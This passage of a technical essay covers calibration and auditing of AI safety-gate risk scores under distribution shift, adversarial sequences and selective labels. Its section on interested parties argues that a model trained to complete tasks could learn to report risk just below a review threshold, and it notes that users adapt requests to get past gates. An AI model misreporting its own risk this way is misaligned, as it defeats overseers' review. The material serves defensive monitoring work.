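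The correction also leaves errors in the original score. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that an error keeps its size in log odds but can grow or shrink in probability. If cases scored 0.990 on the balanced test have a true frequency of 0.995, then at a 1 percent share the corrected score is 0.50 and the true rate is 0.67. An error that shrinks can still lead to the wrong decision. If cases scored 0.45 on the balanced test have a true frequency of 0.70, the corrected score at the same share is 0.008 and the true rate is 0.023. The gate answers these requests, for an average loss of 2.3, when it should review them.

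The operator must also know both shares. If the new share is unknown, the operator can estimate it from unlabelled traffic by guessing a share, correcting every score, taking the average corrected score as the next guess, and repeating until the guess stops changing. In simulations, *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) found that this estimate got worse as calibration worsened, though it was still much better than no correction. A harmful case with a score of exactly zero keeps that score however often the procedure runs. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that many classifiers are overconfident and need calibration before they are used to estimate the new share. For rare harms, an error in the share directly affects the gate. If the operator assumes 1 percent and the truth is 2 percent, every low score is about half what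 it should be.

A limit on the miss rate remains valid after a pure prior probability shift, because it concerns only harmful cases, which become more or less common but otherwise look the same. But the best model may change. Hu found that Gemma-2-9B had the lowest weighted error only when harmful content was common and misses were weighted heavily.

### A change in the mix of cases

In the two-language example, 10 percent of requests were in the other language. Suppose the product becomes popular in a new country and that share rises to 50 percent. The harm rates within each language stay at 0.004 and 0.044, so the overall rate rises from 0.008 to 0.024. The table compares the two versions of the score on 100,000 requests from the new mix.

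| | 0.008 for every request | 0.004 for English, 0.044 for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate forecast from the scores | 0.008 | 0.024 |
| True harm rate | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| Forecast loss | 80,000 | 70,000 |
| True loss | 240,000 | 70,000 |

The single score was perfectly calibrated before the change, while the multicalibrated score is still right after it. Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, explain why. Let w(x) be how many times more common a case x is in the new population than in the old one. If the relation between cases and outcomes hasn't changed, then

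average of (y − p) in the new population = average of w(x) · (y − p) in the old population

Here w is 0.56 for English and 5 for the other language. For the single score, the right side is 0.016, which is exactly how much the forecast harm rate is too low. If the score is multicalibrated for a class of weights that includes w, the right side is close to zero. The operator therefore doesn't need to know which new population will arrive, as long as its weights belong to the class.

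Propensity scoring is the usual way to estimate the average outcome in a new population. It estimates weights for each new population from unlabelled samples, then applies them to the old labels. Kim and colleagues call a predictor universally adaptable if averaging its scores over any new population estimates the average outcome nearly as well.

They tested this on two American health surveys by estimating the share of people who died within 15 years. The share was 27.7 percent in the first survey and 17.6 percent in the second, so using the first figure to estimate the second gives an error of 10.1 percentage points. Propensity scoring reduced the error to 2.4 points, an ordinary machine-learning model to 1.1, and the same model after multicalibration to 0.5. The multicalibrated model did less well where deaths were rare. Among people aged 18 to 24, 2.2 percent died, and its estimate was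 1.8 points too high, compared with 6.0 points for the ordinary model. Even an error of 1.8 points is large relative to the true rate, and a similar relative error would be serious for a gate with a threshold of 0.01.

The class of weights also has to suit the change. In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues exaggerated the differences between two sets of survey respondents. Multicalibration with a form of linear regression had low error throughout. Multicalibration with decision trees worked when a decision tree described the change, but had considerable error when a logistic model described it.

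A large shift in traffic can turn a small average error into a large one. If a group grows from 0.1 percent of traffic to 50 percent, its weight is 500, and a gap of 0.1 in that group adds 0.05 to the average error instead of 0.0001. A language that never occurred in the old data has no finite weight, so the theorem gives no guarantee for it.

Kim and colleagues' guarantee covers the average outcome, which requires only multiaccuracy. A gate also needs accurate harm rates in each action region. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) provides this stronger protection by proving that multicalibration can carry over to the new population under a covariate shift.

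Concept shift is much harder to prepare for. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) extends multicalibration to groups defined by both the case and its outcome. The guarantee holds only if these groups include the ratio of new to old frequency for every combination of case and outcome, so an operator would have to anticipate how the meaning of each kind of request might change.

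### Guarantees for any sequence of cases

People whose requests are blocked by a gate can change them until they get an answer. Harmful requests then collect at low scores, and a score of 0.005 that was correct at launch may later correspond to a harm rate of 0.05. Neither Bayes' rule nor universal adaptability covers this, because the relation between a request's features and harm has changed. Liu and colleagues measured poor calibration on jailbreaks, which is a warning of the same problem.

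Online calibration avoids any assumption about future cases. In each of T rounds, a forecaster chooses a score while an adversary chooses the outcome, and then each learns what the other chose. The total error is

total error = Σ_p | harmful cases with score p − p × (number of cases with score p) |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the total calibration error over T rounds, divided by T. A forecaster can keep this error small against every adversary, but only by making its scores partly random. If the adversary could predict the next score, it would choose a harmless outcome whenever the score was above 0.5 and a harmful one otherwise, and every score would be wrong by at least 0.5.

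The classical upper bound on the total error is about T^(2/3), and *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) explains where it comes from. Suppose a forecaster knows the true probability in each round and reports the nearest of a fixed set of values. Rounding error and noise trade off as they do in binned ECE, so the best number of values is again about T^(1/3). The average error is then about T^(−1/3), which gives a total of about T^(2/3) over T rounds. A theorem from game theory shows that some randomized strategy does as well without knowing the probabilities.

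The table gives the current bounds. The last column ignores constants and logarithmic factors.

| What the forecaster keeps small | Best upper bound on total error | Best lower bound | Rounds for an average error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | T^0.663 | T^0.544 | between 24,000 and 860,000 |
| Multicalibration error | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) | 1,000,000 |
| Smooth calibration error | T^(1/2) | T^(1/2) | 10,000 |

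Dai and Fishelson (2026) prove the upper bound for ECE in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*. Dagan and colleagues had shown in 2025 that an exponent below 2/3 was possible, but not how far below. Both proofs turn forecasting into a board game in which a player places plus and minus signs that later moves can erase. Each sign represents the forecaster's accumulated bias in one direction, so a strategy that leaves few signs on the board gives a small error. Dai and Fishelson's method doesn't produce an efficient algorithm, but *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (2026) describes one with an exponent slightly below 2/3.

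When groups can depend on the prediction, no forecaster can guarantee a multicalibration error that grows more slowly than about T^(2/3) over T predictions. Under plain calibration, a forecaster can lower ECE by deliberately shading some predictions so that errors cancel. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* rules this out with three groups: predictions well above the true probability, well below it, and close to it. Shading causes errors in the first two groups, while unshaded predictions still leave a chance error of about T^(2/3). For a fixed number of groups that depend only on the case, such as a few languages, the operator can run a separate forecaster for each combination of groups and get the same exponent as for plain calibration. *Instance-Adaptive Online Multicalibration* (2026) gives an algorithm whose error is closer to T^(1/2) when the sequence is easy.

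*A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, 2026) proves that T^(1/2) is the best possible rate for smooth calibration error. Against simple coin flips, a forecaster can keep the error smaller by offsetting past errors with slightly biased predictions. Ji and Gu's adversary makes positive outcomes more likely after the forecaster has underestimated them, so the offsetting predictions themselves add to the error. Unlike ECE, this measure allows a deterministic forecaster, which would suit a safety gate better.

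Swap regret is more directly relevant to a gate's decisions. According to *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (2026), the online algorithm of Hu and Wu keeps total swap regret over T rounds at about T^(1/2) for every decision maker with bounded payoffs, regardless of the number of actions. In the running example, where a miss has a loss of 100, keeping the average regret below 0.1 per request would take about a million rounds.

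All these methods need the true outcome after every round, which a gate's operator rarely learns for the requests it answers.

The bounds also don't restrict when the errors occur. After a million requests, an average error of 0.01 allows 10,000 more harmful requests than the scores predicted. At a loss of 100 each, the total loss is the same as from reviewing every request. All 10,000 could come in one week, after someone discovers a way past the gate, and the long-run average would still be within its limit.

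### Labels that the gate prevents

If outcomes are known only for reviewed cases, a gate can look well calibrated while being badly wrong on the cases it answers without review. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) gives the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases the defendant. Medical researchers have long called a similar problem verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes how estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong if only selected patients get the definitive diagnosis. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) points out that the evaluation data come from the same decision system that people want to improve.

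In the rare-harm example, the gate answers a million requests, of which 10,000 have a score of 0.005 but a harm rate of 0.05. Suppose it also reviews another 20,000 requests whose scores are all correct. The labels from these reviews show an ECE of zero and no sign of the 450 unexpected harmful requests among the answered requests. Collecting such labels for another year wouldn't help.

*Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) describes how this problem can perpetuate itself when a system retrains on the labels its own gate allows. If the system wrongly gives a case a low value and suppresses it, the outcome that would correct the value never appears. Theorists study a related problem called apple tasting, in which a learner gets feedback only when it predicts 1 (*Apple Tasting*, 2023).

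A safety gate has an advantage over a court. Nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have returned, but a reviewer can usually judge an answered request from the log. The operator can therefore label a random 2 percent of answered requests:

| Score | Answered | Labelled | Harmful among labelled (expected) | Estimated harmful in all | Forecast from the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
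| 0.001 | 990,000 | 19,800 | about 20 | about 990 | 990 |
| 0.005 | 10,000 | 200 | about 10 | about 500 | 50 |

Each labelled request represents 50 answered ones, so the operator multiplies the counts by 50. The 20,000 reviewed requests all have labels, so the operator counts each of them once when combining the two groups. In general, each label gets a weight of 1 divided by the chance that the operator would select that case.

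If each label adds a loss of 1, the sample adds 20,000, half the loss that correcting the error prevents in every later million requests. Labelling 0.5 percent of requests at the lower score and 10 percent at the higher one takes only 5,950 labels, with weights of 200 and 10 respectively, and includes about 50 harmful requests at the higher score.

Every answered request must have some chance of being selected for labeling. If the operator never labels requests with scores below 0.001, reweighting the labeled requests cannot make up for the missing ones, and attackers who reach those scores will go unnoticed. The operator also needs to label a random sample of refused requests, because otherwise it learns about false alarms mainly from users who complain.

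### Scores from an interested party

So far, errors in the scores have been assumed to be accidental. Feng and Tang (2025), in *Persuasive Calibration*, study a designer who chooses scores to influence the person using them. The designer knows each case's true probability. The user sees only the score and takes the action that would be best for them if it were correct. The designer may choose any scores whose ECE is at most ε.

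The paper's main result describes the best scores for a designer whose payoff depends only on the user's action. These scores can exaggerate in both directions, with low scores below the true frequency and high scores above it, while scores in the middle are exactly calibrated. If the user has only two actions, the designer gives many cases the same score, exactly at the threshold where the user switches actions.

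In the running example, suppose the designer wants the gate to answer as many requests as possible. Of a million requests, half have a harm probability of 0.006 and half have 0.03. With honest scores, the gate answers the safer half and sends the rest to review. The designer can instead give a score of exactly 0.01 to all the safer requests and some of the riskier ones. Answering and reviewing have equal losses at that score, so the gate answers all of these requests under the model's assumption that ties are settled in the designer's favor.

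| Scores | Answered | ECE | Loss forecast from the scores | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 500,000 | 0 | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| Pooled, no miscalibration allowed | 600,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Pooled, ECE of 0.001 allowed | 650,000 | 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 1,100,000 |

Most of the damage occurs even with perfect calibration. The safer requests bring the average down to 0.01, which lets through 100,000 riskier requests and raises the loss to that of reviewing everything. The permitted error then lets the designer add another 50,000 requests. But a stricter limit on ECE isn't always better for the user. Feng and Tang construct an example in which the user does better with a small permitted error than with perfect calibration, because of how the limit changes the designer's choice.

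An auditor who sees only scores and outcomes can't detect the pooling when the ECE is zero. A multicalibration test could detect it if its groups separated the safer requests from the riskier ones, because a score of 0.01 would then correspond to a harm rate of 0.006 in the safer group and 0.03 in the riskier one.

Feng and Tang don't study AI systems that report their own confidence, so applying their theorem to such systems is an inference. Suppose developers train a model to finish tasks, and a reported risk above a threshold interrupts the task for review. Training could then favour reports just below the threshold, even if the model doesn't explicitly intend to mislead. A company that earns more when its gate interrupts fewer users might have a similar incentive when choosing among scores that all pass an ECE limit. The theorem shows what a designer could gain under its assumptions,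 but it isn't evidence that any model or company does this.

If the inference is right, an operator should look for unusually many scores just on the side of the threshold where the model answers, and label a random sample of them. It would also be safer to take the score from a separate model that isn't rewarded in training for completing tasks without interruption, and to keep the gate's decisions out of the reward for the model being judged.

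### When to audit again

The assumptions behind the guarantees suggest which changes should lead to a new audit.

| Change | What may no longer hold | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| An update to the model whose activations a probe reads | the relation between scores and harm, for every request | new labels in each action region |
| A new policy on what counts as harmful | the old labels | the old sample, relabelled under the new policy |
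| A new language, topic or product | calibration in groups with few or no labels | random labels from the new group |
| A reported way past the gate | harm rates at low scores | random answered requests and requests that resemble the reported method |
| New losses for misses, false alarms or review | guarantees that covered only the old action regions | labels near the new thresholds |
| New reviewers or a new labelling model | the error rate of the labels | second opinions on a sample |

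An operator can prepare for planned changes. Before a model update, the operator can score the same labelled requests with the old and new versions to check whether the thresholds still suit the new scores. When adding a new language, the operator can send every request in that language to review until labels on about 300 randomly chosen requests show that the harm rate at low scores is below the running example's threshold of 0.01.

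Unplanned changes require continuous monitoring. A sudden change in the share of requests that the gate reviews or refuses is a useful warning that needs no labels. But tracking this share can't reveal a few hundred extra harmful requests among a million answered ones, so the operator also needs a regular random sample.

Suppose the operator labels 300 answered requests each week and starts an audit if three or more are harmful. If the true harm rate is 0.001, chance alone triggers an audit about once every five years. If the rate rises to 0.02, the first week's sample has about a 94 percent chance of triggering one. The harm rate in a smaller group of requests can rise sharply without changing the overall rate this much, so a language or topic in which a miss would be especially harmful needs its own sample.
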